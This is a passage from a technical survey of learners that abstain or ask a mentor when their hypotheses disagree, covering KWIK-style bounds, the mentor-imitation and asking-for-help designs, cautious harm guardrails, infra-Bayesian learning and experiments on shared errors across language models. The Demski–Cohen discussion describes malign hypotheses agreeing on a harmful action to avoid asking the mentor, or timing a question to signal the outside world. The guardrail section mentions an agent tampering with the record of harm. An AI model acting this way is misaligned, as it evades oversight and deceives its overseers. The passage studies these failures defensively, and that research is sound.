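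The learner needs fewer labels because it no longer has to determine the more likely label for every input. Suppose the label of some input is "yes" with a probability of either 50.1% or 49.9%. Finding out which takes on the order of a million labels, and the better answer would still be wrong 49.9% of the time. Outputting ⊥ incurs a loss of 0.49 and requires no labels.

At a price of 0.49, however, the savings appear only when the designer wants very high accuracy, because the number of labels also grows like 1/p². For threshold rules and a failure probability of 5%, the formula gives the following figures, ignoring constants:

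| Price of ⊥ | ε | Labels with ⊥ | Labels without ⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.001 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 0.49 | 0.001 | 4.2 million | 1 million |
| 0.49 | 0.0001 | 5.7 million | 100 million |

The learner may still make mistakes when it answers. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy describe this as a less ambitious goal than matching the best hypothesis on every answered input, and it is why their savings are larger. The learner misclassifies the American tank in a sunlit wood, as either rule would, and this counts as a full mistake.

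Lowering the penalty for ⊥ does not fix this. Suppose the penalty is 0.01. A learner can then meet the guarantee by never answering if the best hypothesis is wrong about at least 1% of requests. If the best hypothesis is wrong about one request in 1,000, the learner may be wrong about the same requests, however serious they are.

### Adversarial inputs and arbitrary labels

LESS, reliable learning and the version that penalizes abstention all need training examples that resemble the inputs the learner will later receive. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* lets an adversary insert its own inputs, but still assumes that every label follows a rule in H. The 2023 paper notes that its model could be extended to arbitrary labels. Heinzler took the first step toward this extension with noisy threshold rules, and also corrected inaccuracies in the paper's arguments.

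*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) gives the first general guarantee without realizability. The adversary may now choose all the labels as well as any number of inputs. A ⊥ still counts against the learner only if the input came from the fixed distribution. Mistakes count only when they exceed the number made by the best hypothesis in hindsight.

The method uses brackets, which are pairs of rules with a hypothesis between them. Suppose the best rule for the shelf is that it holds up to 3 kg. One bracket around this rule predicts that the shelf holds up to 2.9 kg and breaks above 3.1 kg, and outputs ⊥ in between. Wherever the bracket answers, it agrees with the 3 kg rule, so it only makes mistakes that the rule also makes. If weights between 2.9 and 3.1 kg are rare in the fixed distribution, few of its ⊥s count.

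The learner does not know the distribution or which inputs the adversary inserted. It proceeds as follows:

1. It divides the run into blocks and outputs ⊥ throughout the first one.
2. At the start of each later block, it builds a new collection of brackets that covers all of H. No earlier input may fall into the gap of any bracket.
3. In each round, it picks a bracket at random, with probabilities that depend on the brackets' weights, and follows it. It then lowers the weight of every bracket that gave a wrong answer.

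The inserted inputs do not weaken step 2, because they only add more points that the gaps cannot contain. The earlier inputs also include all those drawn so far from the fixed distribution. If many of these fell outside a gap, the next one drawn will probably fall outside it too.

For threshold rules, with a million rounds and blocks of 10,000, the learner makes on average at most about 26,000 more mistakes than the best rule. About 20,000 of its ⊥s count against it, plus a much smaller number that grows with the logarithm of the run's length. Under realizability, Blanchard and colleagues' learner needs only about 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 counted ⊥s, ignoring constants, if the adversary fixes its inputs in advance.

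The earlier method of Yu and Blanchard does not carry over, because it multiplies the number of mistakes its best component makes. This is acceptable when the best component makes almost none, but if the best rule in H is wrong in 5% of rounds, even a small factor makes the guarantee useless.

Montasser also considers a version in which the learner sees the label only on rounds where it answers, the reverse of the KWIK protocol. The guarantee is almost the same and compares the learner with the best hypothesis only on those rounds.

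The method works only if a moderate number of simple brackets can cover the class. Linear rules and neural networks whose units output only 0 or 1 meet this condition, but some classes with a finite VC dimension do not.

The comparison with the best hypothesis again does not count mistakes caused by a concept missing from H. Suppose every hypothesis treats requests to publish private letters as harmless. An adversary can insert 100,000 such requests, and the learner may answer "harmless" each time. The best hypothesis makes the same 100,000 mistakes, so none of the learner's mistakes count as excess.

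| Method | Assumption on inputs | Assumption on H | Promise | What is counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agnostic selective classification | Independent draws from one distribution | Finite VC dimension | With high probability, every answer matches the best hypothesis | Share of inputs with ⊥ |
| Reliable agnostic learning | Independent draws from one distribution | Contains a rule that never makes the forbidden error | The forbidden error occurs on at most a fraction ε of inputs | Other errors, or ⊥s, beyond those of the best reliable rule or pair |
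| Conformal prediction | Exchangeable with the calibration data | None | The set contains the true label with a probability of, say, 95% | Sets that miss the true label |
| Online conformal prediction | None, but a label must follow every round | None | The share of misses approaches the chosen rate | Sets that miss the true label |
| Abstention at a price | Independent draws from one distribution | Finite VC dimension | The total cost is at most ε above the best hypothesis's error rate | Mistakes, plus ⊥s at a fixed price |
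| Injected inputs, realizable | Draws from one distribution, plus any number of inserted inputs | Contains the target; finite VC dimension | Few mistakes and few ⊥s | All mistakes; ⊥s only on inputs from the distribution |
| Injected inputs, agnostic | Draws from one distribution, plus any number of inserted inputs | A moderate number of simple brackets covers it | Few mistakes beyond those of the best hypothesis, and few ⊥s | Excess mistakes; ⊥s only on inputs from the distribution |

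## Safety designs that ask a mentor when hypotheses disagree

An agent that acts on its answers may not be able to make up for a mistake, because one wrong action can change every input that follows or do irreparable harm. Several safety researchers have therefore designed agents that leave uncertain decisions to a mentor, who shows them what to do. As in KWIK learning, the agent acts only when it has good grounds to, and it should need the mentor less over time. Most of these designs also assume realizability, either for the mentor's policy or for a theory of the whole environment.

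### Imitating a mentor

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that tries to act as its mentor would. The agent's environment never restarts, whereas earlier theory assumed that it restarts after each attempt, as if a driving agent got a new car after every crash.

Each hypothesis is a policy that gives a probability for every action the mentor might take, given everything that has happened so far. The agent starts with a prior weight for each policy and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the mentor acts. In each round:

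1. It ranks the policies by weight. It keeps a policy if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept policy gives, and takes the action with that probability.
3. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the mentor to act.

Suppose four policies have weights of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and α is 0.1. The agent keeps the first three. If they assign probabilities of 60%, 50% and 70% to the mentor braking, the agent has a 50% chance of braking, a 30% chance of driving on and a 20% chance of asking the mentor. If every policy picked a single action with certainty, the agent would act when the kept policies agreed and otherwise ask, as in enumeration.

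Cohen and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy is in the class. If its prior weight is w, the policy stays among the kept policies forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. With w = 1% and α = 0.0001, this probability is at least 99%.

This follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose the true policy gives an action probability p and a rival gives it q. When the mentor takes this action, the rival's odds against the true policy are multiplied by q/p. The mentor takes it with probability p, so the average factor is the sum of p × q/p over all actions, which is the sum of the q's, or 1. The odds against the true policy therefore do not rise on average, and the probability that its weight ever falls below δ times its prior weight is at most δ.

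The p's cancel only because the mentor follows one of the policies. Suppose the mentor chooses between two routes by tossing a fair coin, but the agent has only two policies, which give the left route a 40% and a 60% chance. With equal prior weights and α = 0.0001, the agent asks in one round out of five until the mentor has taken one route 23 more times than the other, which takes 529 questions on average. The agent then keeps only one policy, so it never asks again, and because it updates its weights only when the mentor acts, it also stops learning.

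If θₜ is the probability that the agent asks in round t, and |A| is the number of possible actions, the theorem on questions is

E[θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + …] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

This is weaker than a KWIK bound, because a finite sum of cubes still allows infinitely many questions. If the agent asked with probability 1/√t in round t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but it would ask about 2,000 times in the first million rounds and keep asking after that. The bound is also very large, at about 4.8 quadrillion for two actions, w = 1% and α = 0.0001. Since each cube is at most 1, the theorem doesn't limit how often the agent asks in the first 4.8 quadrillion rounds.

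In a small simulation, the imitator asked for help far less often than the theorem's limit allows. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, choosing four yes-or-no features at random with probabilities that suit each client. There are 531,441 candidate policies. Over 20 runs of 32,768 rounds, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average, or for about one request in 25, and no client quit. If all policies had equal prior weight, the theorem's limit for this case would be above 10⁵⁰. The candidates included the true policy by design, so the realizability assumption held.

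Cohen and colleagues also show that events that are very unlikely with the mentor in charge remain unlikely with the imitator, but only if neither the mentor nor the environment responds differently depending on which of the two acted. The bound on an event's probability under the imitator falls very slowly as its probability under the mentor falls. With the same values of w and α, an event would need a probability below about 10^(−73,000) under the mentor before the bound dropped below 1. Cohen and colleagues suggest that asking the mentor for a while at the start would usually raise the true policy's weight and improve the constants.

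The paper notes that the class can include every program that computes a policy in linear time, with each program's prior weight halving for every extra bit of length. This makes realizability more plausible, but a program of 1,000 bits has a weight of about 10^(−301), and α has to be even smaller. The designer also has to choose α without knowing w. The paper concedes that "in many contexts, the realizability assumption is infeasible". It suggests that the imitator might still be safe if the best approximation of the mentor rarely causes bad events, but does not prove this.

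### Demski and Cohen on realistic hypotheses

Cohen and Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, discussed on an online forum whether such a design could work in practice. They were concerned about malign hypotheses, like the malicious predictors that worried Taylor. One accurate, benign policy among those the agent keeps is enough to block these hypotheses, because the agent takes an action no more often than each of those policies would.

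Demski doubted that the agent's top hypotheses would always include a benign one. Suppose the agent imitates Sally, who has firm opinions about flowers, butter and many other things. No realistic hypothesis predicts all of them correctly from the start. A benign hypothesis, Ted, happens to predict her opinions about flowers correctly, and a malign one, Jerry, her opinions about butter. If butter unexpectedly becomes important in Sally's life, Ted loses so much weight that the agent drops it. In an unlucky case, all the top 100 hypotheses are malign, and they can agree on a harmful action, so that the agent doesn't ask the mentor.

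Cohen replied that missing information should affect malign and benign hypotheses alike. If a malign hypothesis contains information about butter but not flowers, there should be a benign one with the same information, so the outcome depends on how much weight each kind has overall. Cohen acknowledged that an efficient search might fail to find the benign version.

They also disagreed about whether there is a best hypothesis at all. Demski argued that assuming there is one amounts to assuming realizability. Without that assumption, the leading hypothesis can keep changing forever, and a good hypothesis may fall below any threshold. Cohen answered that in a run of finite length, some hypothesis is best at the end. Its weight can never have been extremely small, because it would not have recovered, so a low enough α would have kept it. In an endless run, Cohen argued, an intelligent system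 would come up with new hypotheses, such as one that covers both butter and flowers.

In the example of the two routes, no fixed α keeps both policies forever, as Demski feared. A low enough α keeps both for a run of 10,000 of the mentor's choices, but it has to be well below 10^(−14), and the limit on questions grows with the cube of 1/α. Cohen's answer for endless runs depends on a growing hypothesis class, which the theorems do not cover.

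Demski also doubted realizability because the computer that runs the agent may influence the person the agent imitates, and no hypothesis inside the computer can model the whole computer. Cohen answered that the hypotheses have to model only the mentor, and that the computer is not among the main influences on a person's behaviour. Cohen added that the theory deals with a setting that lacks the realizability problem and does not claim to solve that problem.

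Demski pointed out that training a neural network produces one hypothesis at a time, so comparing N hypotheses takes N times as much computation. Networks trained the same way may also share faults. Cohen thought that getting diverse hypotheses from neural networks might be hard but was at least a clear problem, and linked it to the 2016 MIRI agenda. Demski knew people who had thought about the approach for a long time and concluded that it was fruitless.

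By the end, Demski worried mainly that a malign hypothesis can choose when to trigger a question and so send a signal to the outside world. Cohen thought this danger was small, because a hypothesis that disagrees with the mentor loses its weight after one question. Choosing one moment out of a million conveys only about 20 bits.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues describe an agent that asks the mentor for help when its situation is too unlike those in which the mentor has already helped, whether or not its hypotheses agree.

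In this model, an action's payoff is its probability of avoiding catastrophe (any irreparable harm) in that round. The agent tries to maximise the product of all payoffs, which is its chance of getting through the whole run without catastrophe. A low average error is not enough, because actions that are each 99.9% safe give only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. The regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. As the run gets longer, both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor should approach zero. The agent never observes payoffs, only what the mentor does when asked.

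To learn from the mentor, the agent must be able to transfer knowledge between similar inputs, an assumption Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Under this assumption, applying the mentor's action for one input to another input a distance s away lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × s, for some constant L.

They prove that this is not enough on its own. Suppose inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and knowing which one doesn't help with the other sections. With L = 1, the wrong action can carry a risk of 1 in 20,000 in the middle of a section, falling to zero at the edges. In a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 questions must guess in at least 9,000 sections. It takes about 450,000 wrong actions with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of avoiding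 catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would have been certain to avoid it.

Plaut and colleagues therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows and could learn if mistakes were harmless. This is the design's realizability assumption, and it allows the mentor's policy to be far from optimal. The class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the inputs come from distributions that are not too concentrated.

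The algorithm combines an ordinary learner with a check for unfamiliar inputs. The learner weights each policy by its record, updates the weights by asking the mentor in a few randomly chosen rounds, and proposes an action. The agent then finds the most similar earlier input on which it asked for help and the mentor took the proposed action. If the distance to that input exceeds a threshold, the agent asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. The learner limits the number of mistakes, and local generalization limits the loss from each one to L times the threshold.

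In Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, a more general version of the proof gives slightly different rates. If n numbers describe each input and the run has T rounds, the results are as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| | First algorithm | Later algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Regret shrinks like | T^(−1/(2n+1)) | T^(−1/(2n+2)) |
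| Questions grow like | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Questions in a million rounds, n = 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| Questions in a million rounds, n = 2 | 251,000 | 100,000 |
| Questions in a million rounds, n = 10 | 720,000 | 534,000 |
| Questions in a million rounds, n = 100 | 966,000 | 934,000 |

The agent eventually becomes self-sufficient, but if each input consists of 100 numbers, it would still ask the mentor in more than nine rounds out of ten after a million rounds. This is because the mentor's examples have to cover an n-dimensional space, where n is how many numbers each input contains, and the number of examples needed grows exponentially with n. Plaut and colleagues suggest that collecting examples in advance could reduce the number needed from the mentor.

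The rates also depend on realizability. Suppose n = 1, L = 1, and the closest policy in the class differs from the mentor's in 1% of a million rounds. If the learner does no better than that policy, it proposes 10,000 wrong actions. The later algorithm's threshold is 0.001, so each mistake may add up to 0.001 to the risk. The resulting limit on the total risk is 10, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. A smaller threshold would reduce the risk from each mistake, but with two or more dimensions, bringing the total down to 0.1 could require a question in nearly every round. The limit on the risk from a single mistake still holds, because it comes from local generalization and does not depend on the policy class.

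The later paper also applies the method to agents whose actions have lasting effects. To show why this is hard, it describes a choice between two doors, one leading to Heaven, where reward is high forever, and the other to Hell, where reward is low forever. No agent can learn which is which by trial and error. Plaut and colleagues measure regret by comparing the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Some other definitions of regret would count an agent in Hell as successful as long as it made the best of its situation.

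This regret has two parts. One measures how much worse the agent's situations are than those the mentor would have reached, and the other measures how much worse the agent's actions are than what the mentor would do in the agent's situations. If the agent avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor for every possible payoff function, both parts are small compared with T. Earlier results of this kind, including one by the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy, assumed finitely many situations, so the agent could eventually ask about all of them.

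Local generalization requires a suitable measure of distance. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, the measure has to place them far apart. Plaut and colleagues argue that the agent only needs to recognise when an input is unfamiliar, without knowing how the measure works. However, their proof assumes that the agent recognises unfamiliar inputs perfectly, and nobody knows how to build a detector that does. If the measure leaves out privacy, publishing a friend's diary may look very similar to publishing a travel blog, so the agent will not ask its mentor.

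Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a newer result, by Liaw and Plaut (2026), for agents without a mentor. The agent can either follow a policy from its training or take a safe action with zero reward. It observes the policy's reward only when it follows the policy, the reverse of the KWIK protocol. It follows the policy first in familiar situations, then gradually in less familiar ones. If the situations are independent draws from one distribution and rewards never change abruptly between similar situations, its average loss compared with the best choices approaches zero. The proof does not require a correct hypothesis about the rewards, but does not rule out serious errors along the way.

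### Upper limits on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same caution to a guardrail, a separate program that blocks an agent's actions if they are too likely to cause harm. Each hypothesis is a theory of the world that predicts the probability of harm from a proposed action. The paper compares the hypotheses to a committee in which one unknown member is right. The majority may be wrong about a danger, but the most pessimistic member's estimate is always at least as high as the correct member's.

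To avoid blocking everything, the guardrail consults only theories that are still plausible. It uses the same rule as the imitator, with weights based on the data so far, and takes the highest probability of harm among the theories it keeps. Suppose there are three theories:

| Theory | Weight | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 0.1% |
| Second | 9% | 2% |
| Third | 1% | 60% |

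The weighted average is 0.87%, so a guardrail that used the average and blocked anything above 1% would allow the action. With α = 0.05, the cautious guardrail keeps the first two theories and blocks the action because of the second. With α = 0.005, it also keeps the third, and its estimate rises to 60%.

If the true theory has prior weight w and α is below δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the cautious estimate never falls below the true probability of harm for any action, even if the data distribution changes over time. The proof is essentially the same as for the imitator, and again requires the true theory to be on the list with a prior weight above zero.

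For independent data from a single distribution, a simpler rule is enough. The guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by its predicted probability of harm and uses the prediction of the theory with the highest product. With enough data, the true theory has the highest weight, so any theory with a higher product must predict a higher probability of harm than the true one. But the guardrail cannot detect when it has enough data.

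Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing, the weights in this simpler case concentrate on the closest theories. The limit on harm can still fail, because one of these theories may predict ordinary events very well and still assign a rare kind of harm a probability near zero.

One experiment tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a reward is too high. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, including the true one. With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With a large α, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average. A guarantee with 95% probability would require α below 0.00005. So even when realizability holds, a setting strict enough for the guarantee may leave the agent very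 few actions it can take.

A cautious guardrail may also help if the agent could tamper with the record of harm. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the system records it. The ratio of their weights stays constant as long as the recording works. With a small enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories until the recording first fails, so it can block the first attempt at tampering if tampering is harm under the correct theory.

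Later work replaces the list of theories with a trained predictor. *Latent Coherence* (2026) describes the Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded. Its predictor learns to approximate Bayesian probabilities for statements in ordinary language, including possible explanations of the data, and does not pursue goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) adds a guardrail that withholds a prediction if giving it would raise the predicted odds of harm too much compared with abstaining. The threshold applies to the increase in the natural logarithm of the odds, so a threshold of 0.69 blocks any answer that would double them, however low or high they start. People define harm in ordinary language, and the predictor can account for several interpretations of the definition.

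Training the predictor also penalises inconsistent probabilities. For example, its direct answer to a question should match the average of its answers under each possible explanation. But consistent probabilities can still leave out the true explanation. If the prior assigns an explanation zero probability, no amount of data can add it to the predictor's estimate of harm.

Bengio and colleagues had already listed this as an open problem. They suggested that a guardrail might work with partial explanations, like the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong, and so might not need one theory that describes everything correctly.

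### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning with such partial descriptions. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* presents it as a response to cases where an agent does not, or cannot, consider the true environment possible when it starts learning.

Suppose the bin lorry comes on Thursdays, except in weeks with a public holiday, when it comes on Fridays. Each of the newcomer's seven original rules names a single day, so the newcomer settles on Thursday, parks in the street on Fridays and eventually blocks the lorry.

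Now suppose each hypothesis instead rules out every day except two neighbouring ones, without specifying which of the two the lorry will come on or why. "Thursday or Friday" is then true, although it doesn't mention holidays. It would also be true if the driver tossed a coin each week to pick between the two days. The class still has only seven hypotheses, but a single one can be true in many possible worlds.

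Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, called a credal set. It is true if the real distribution is always in the set, even if that distribution changes each time. The agent scores each action by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set for that action, then picks the action with the highest score. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives an example in which the set is an interval of probabilities for drawing a red ball from an urn. If the interval runs from 30% to 60%, a bet that pays 1 for red is worth 0.3, and a bet that pays 1 for any other colour is worth 0.4.

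If moving the car costs 1 and blocking the lorry costs 10, the newcomer who believes "Thursday or Friday" moves the car on both days and never pays more than 2 a week. To find this hypothesis, the newcomer can act on any hypothesis that the lorry's arrivals have not yet contradicted. As in enumeration, each contradiction eliminates a hypothesis but never the true one, so there can be at most six contradictions. Here, though, the newcomer learns from costly surprises instead of by asking.

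Kosoy studied the general problem for bandits. Each action has an unknown credal set, and in every round an adversary picks a distribution from it. Regret is the difference between the best reward the program could have guaranteed if it had known the sets and the reward it received. Kosoy proved an upper bound on this regret for classes that resemble linear functions.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the theory to agents whose actions affect later situations. In one of its examples, each hypothesis recommends one action per situation and gives a minimum for the average of a combination of the immediate reward and the value of the next situation. It predicts nothing about the other actions. The paper describes the realizability assumption as "much weaker and more realistic" in this framework. Its upper and lower bounds on regret don't match, but they are close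 enough to determine for which hypothesis classes regret can grow no faster than the number of rounds raised to some power less than one.

The announcement *new paper infra bayesian decision estimation theory* notes that the results do not address computational efficiency. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies that problem for bandits. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements infra-Bayesian agents for small, finite problems.

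The agent gives up some reward in exchange for the weaker assumption. Someone who knew about the holidays would move the car only once a week. The newcomer keeps moving it twice and has no regret, because regret is measured only against what the true hypothesis guarantees. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* points out that this guarantee is an easier target than the best hypothesis in hindsight.

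Infra-Bayesianism does not protect an agent from irreversible mistakes either. The newcomer can recover after blocking the lorry six times, but an agent choosing between Heaven and Hell cannot recover from one wrong choice. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes such traps as a big open question for both theories, whose regret bounds cover only classes in which the agent can recover from its actions.

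At least one of the partial hypotheses still has to be true. A designer can ensure this by including one that allows every outcome, but that hypothesis guarantees nothing. "Arithmetic questions are harmless" is probably true, but it lets an assistant help with little else, as in reliable agnostic learning. "Requests that cause no injury or financial loss are harmless" would let it help with far more, but the friend's diary is a counterexample.

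## Experiments with learners that answer only on agreement

Several researchers have built learners that answer only when their hypotheses agree, and measured how often the answers are right. In most of these experiments, a correct hypothesis was available. Tests of language models come closer to the case where there is no correct hypothesis.

### Translating questions into database queries

Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, trained a system to translate questions into database queries. Each hypothesis is a table of the query terms each word contributes, and the terms for a question are the sum of the terms for its words. The system answers if every table that fits the training examples gives the same terms for the question. Otherwise it outputs "don't know".

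Suppose the training examples are "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa". None of them shows which word contributes which term. The system can still translate "area of Ohio" by taking the query for "area of Iowa", subtracting the query for "cities in Iowa" and adding the query for "cities in Ohio". The agent on the three paths worked out the cost of a new stretch in the same way.

If the entries in a table may be fractions, infinitely many tables can fit the examples, but the system needs to compare only two. It picks one from the interior of the set of fitting tables and another at random from a small ball around the first. If the fitting tables disagree about a question, those that give the same answer as the first table form a thin slice of the set, like a sheet of paper in a room. The second table lands on that slice with probability zero. So if the two tables agree, all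 the fitting tables do, with probability 1.

The main test used GeoQuery, a collection of 880 questions about US geography, with 600 for training and 280 for testing. The system found the right terms for 70% of the test questions and the complete query for 59%, without making any errors. The best existing system answered more questions, but about 9% of its answers were wrong. With no errors in about 165 complete queries, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.8%, at 95% confidence.

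Khani and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are false for real questions. For example, "largest" means "longest" for a river and "biggest" for a city, so no table of single words can be correct for both. They therefore used pairs of neighbouring words. When no table fitted all the examples, they found the one with the smallest total error and dropped every example it did not match exactly.

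Dropping examples restores agreement without supplying the missing concept. If the system had used single words, and most training examples with "largest" had been about cities, it might have dropped the river examples as noise. All the remaining tables could then have agreed on the wrong query for "largest river". The perfect score therefore depends partly on choices the researchers made for this collection, and test questions from the same collection cannot show how the system would handle a new use of a word.

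In tests on artificial data, the true table was in the class. The system's answers stayed correct even when the researchers chose the worst training examples for it, although it answered fewer questions. A single table fitted by least squares made errors. The system's answers also stayed correct when the researchers corrupted some training outputs, provided that the system was given the maximum number of changes and kept every table that mismatched the training outputs no more than that many times. This limit resembles an exception bound, and the system answered fewer questions as the limit rose.

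The researchers also tried requesting labels only for inputs that were not combinations of earlier ones, which is the rule the noise-free KWIK learner for linear functions uses. The system then needed half as many labels to answer the same share of questions.

### Agents that explore and agents that guess

The stock-market experiment by Walsh and colleagues also included an agent that always relied on its ordinary regression and never explored deliberately. It learned more slowly than the agents using the new KWIK algorithm but did better than the one that occasionally acted at random. Guessing trapped the agent on the three paths, but this result shows that it does not always do so.

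The hypothesis class of each of these agents contained the true model. The reward was a sum of separate contributions, and the regression agents knew which variables each contribution depended on, so they only had to estimate the amounts. None of the runs tested what a KWIK agent would do if, for example, two stocks were worth more together than apart.

Two other tests used a painting and polishing task and a small maze in which the agent slips sideways a fifth of the time. The researchers had again supplied the right class, and the agents knew every possible effect of each action and had to learn only the probabilities. The KWIK agent could combine evidence from different situations, so it learned much faster than an agent that estimated the probability of each distinguishable outcome separately.

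### STAND and the problems of version spaces

In *STAND*, Weitekamp, Smith and colleagues (2024) study programs that learn from a person who demonstrates a task and then marks the program's attempts as right or wrong. The program has to learn when each of its rules applies. A teacher might use such a program to build a maths tutor.

The hardest test used artificial data with 400 features and 100 training examples, only 20 of them negative. An example was positive if either of two short lists of conditions held. On 2,000 new examples, about half of them positive, the STAND algorithm was right 92.8% of the time and an ordinary decision tree 88.6%. VSSM, a method based on version spaces, was right 55.5% of the time, little better than chance.

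Weitekamp and colleagues suggest the large number of features is the likely reason. Suppose the features are all yes-or-no and the target is a single list of conditions. Five random positive examples agree by chance on about 400/2⁴ = 25 irrelevant features. The rule might require any combination of these, so more than 33 million candidate rules fit the five examples. A learner that answers only when all the candidates agree can classify a new example as positive only if it matches the five on all 25 features.

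Rules with "or" make this worse. If the class allows any number of alternatives, one rule that always fits is a list of the positive examples seen so far. That rule classifies every new example as negative, so the learner can never be sure that a new example is positive. VSSM combines several smaller version spaces to cope with such rules, but this was not enough here.

*AI2T* (2024), which describes a tutor-building system that uses STAND, mentions another problem called version-space collapse. A single marking error can eliminate every hypothesis, and learning then fails completely. The artificial data contained no marking errors, so collapse does not explain VSSM's low score.

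STAND builds on decision trees, which classify an example by applying a series of tests to its features. An ordinary decision-tree algorithm keeps only the best test at each step. STAND also keeps tests that are nearly as good, so it stores many trees at once, and these trees share branches to save memory.

STAND's certainty score combines how well the trees agree about a new example with how closely the example resembles the training examples that reach the same leaves. The score can therefore be low even if all the trees give the same answer, whereas enumeration always answers when its remaining hypotheses agree.

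When STAND predicted "yes" with 100% certainty, it was right 99.71% of the time. After 25 examples of each of three more realistic tasks, including fraction arithmetic, its accuracy was above 99.4%. It also handled noisy data about as well as other tree methods. VSSM's one advantage was that it almost never repeated an error it had already corrected, while STAND sometimes did.

In the artificial test, the target was always a combination of features available to STAND. Even then, about three in 1,000 of the positive answers it gave with full certainty were wrong. If the target depended on a feature missing from STAND's feature list, no tree could contain the right rule, and an example that differed from a training example only in that feature would look identical to it.

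### Agreement between separately trained models

Neural networks have no explicit list of hypotheses to check for agreement, so a designer can instead train several networks and treat their agreement as a sign that an answer is right. But a few networks may represent the version space poorly. For example, ten networks trained on the same tank pictures might all learn to classify by brightness, and none would represent the other rule that fits the pictures, which is whether they contain a tank.

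*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistake. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On another set, answered by 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer keys, since models that give the correct answer to a wrongly marked question are counted as sharing an error.

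Shared errors make extra models less useful. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine models with an average error correlation of 0.39 provide as much information as

9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent ones. All nine were right on 290 items out of 1,000 and wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. A system that required unanimity would therefore answer at most 341 of these items. If the nine models always gave the same wrong answer when they all failed, 15% of the system's answers would be wrong.

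Correlations between pairs of models are not enough to predict how often all of them fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and any two of them are both wrong on a quarter, as if their errors were independent. All three may still be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or never. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) therefore counted joint failures directly. On 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), all 67 models tested failed. On each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. But when Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, all the models failed on the same ten.

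These figures are upper limits on how often a unanimous answer would be wrong, because models that are all wrong may still disagree, in which case the system outputs ⊥. They also show why unanimity is safer than a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so a unanimous answer could have been wrong on at most 1.6% of all questions. In most of the majority vote's errors, at least one model had the right answer but was outvoted, and the cases where no model is right are harder for a safety system.

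*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes six cases in which four models gave the same wrong answer. In one, all four computed a reaction energy per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram. The models shared a convention, so their agreement hid an ambiguity in the question that a careful person might have asked about. This is close to the failure that the 2016 MIRI agenda was meant to prevent. The paper also argues that agreement between models can be a better guide to correct reasoning than models trained to check each step, so agreement may be useful on average and still miss these cases.

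Choosing models from different companies may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked pairs of models whether fixed claims were true. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both accept a false claim at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

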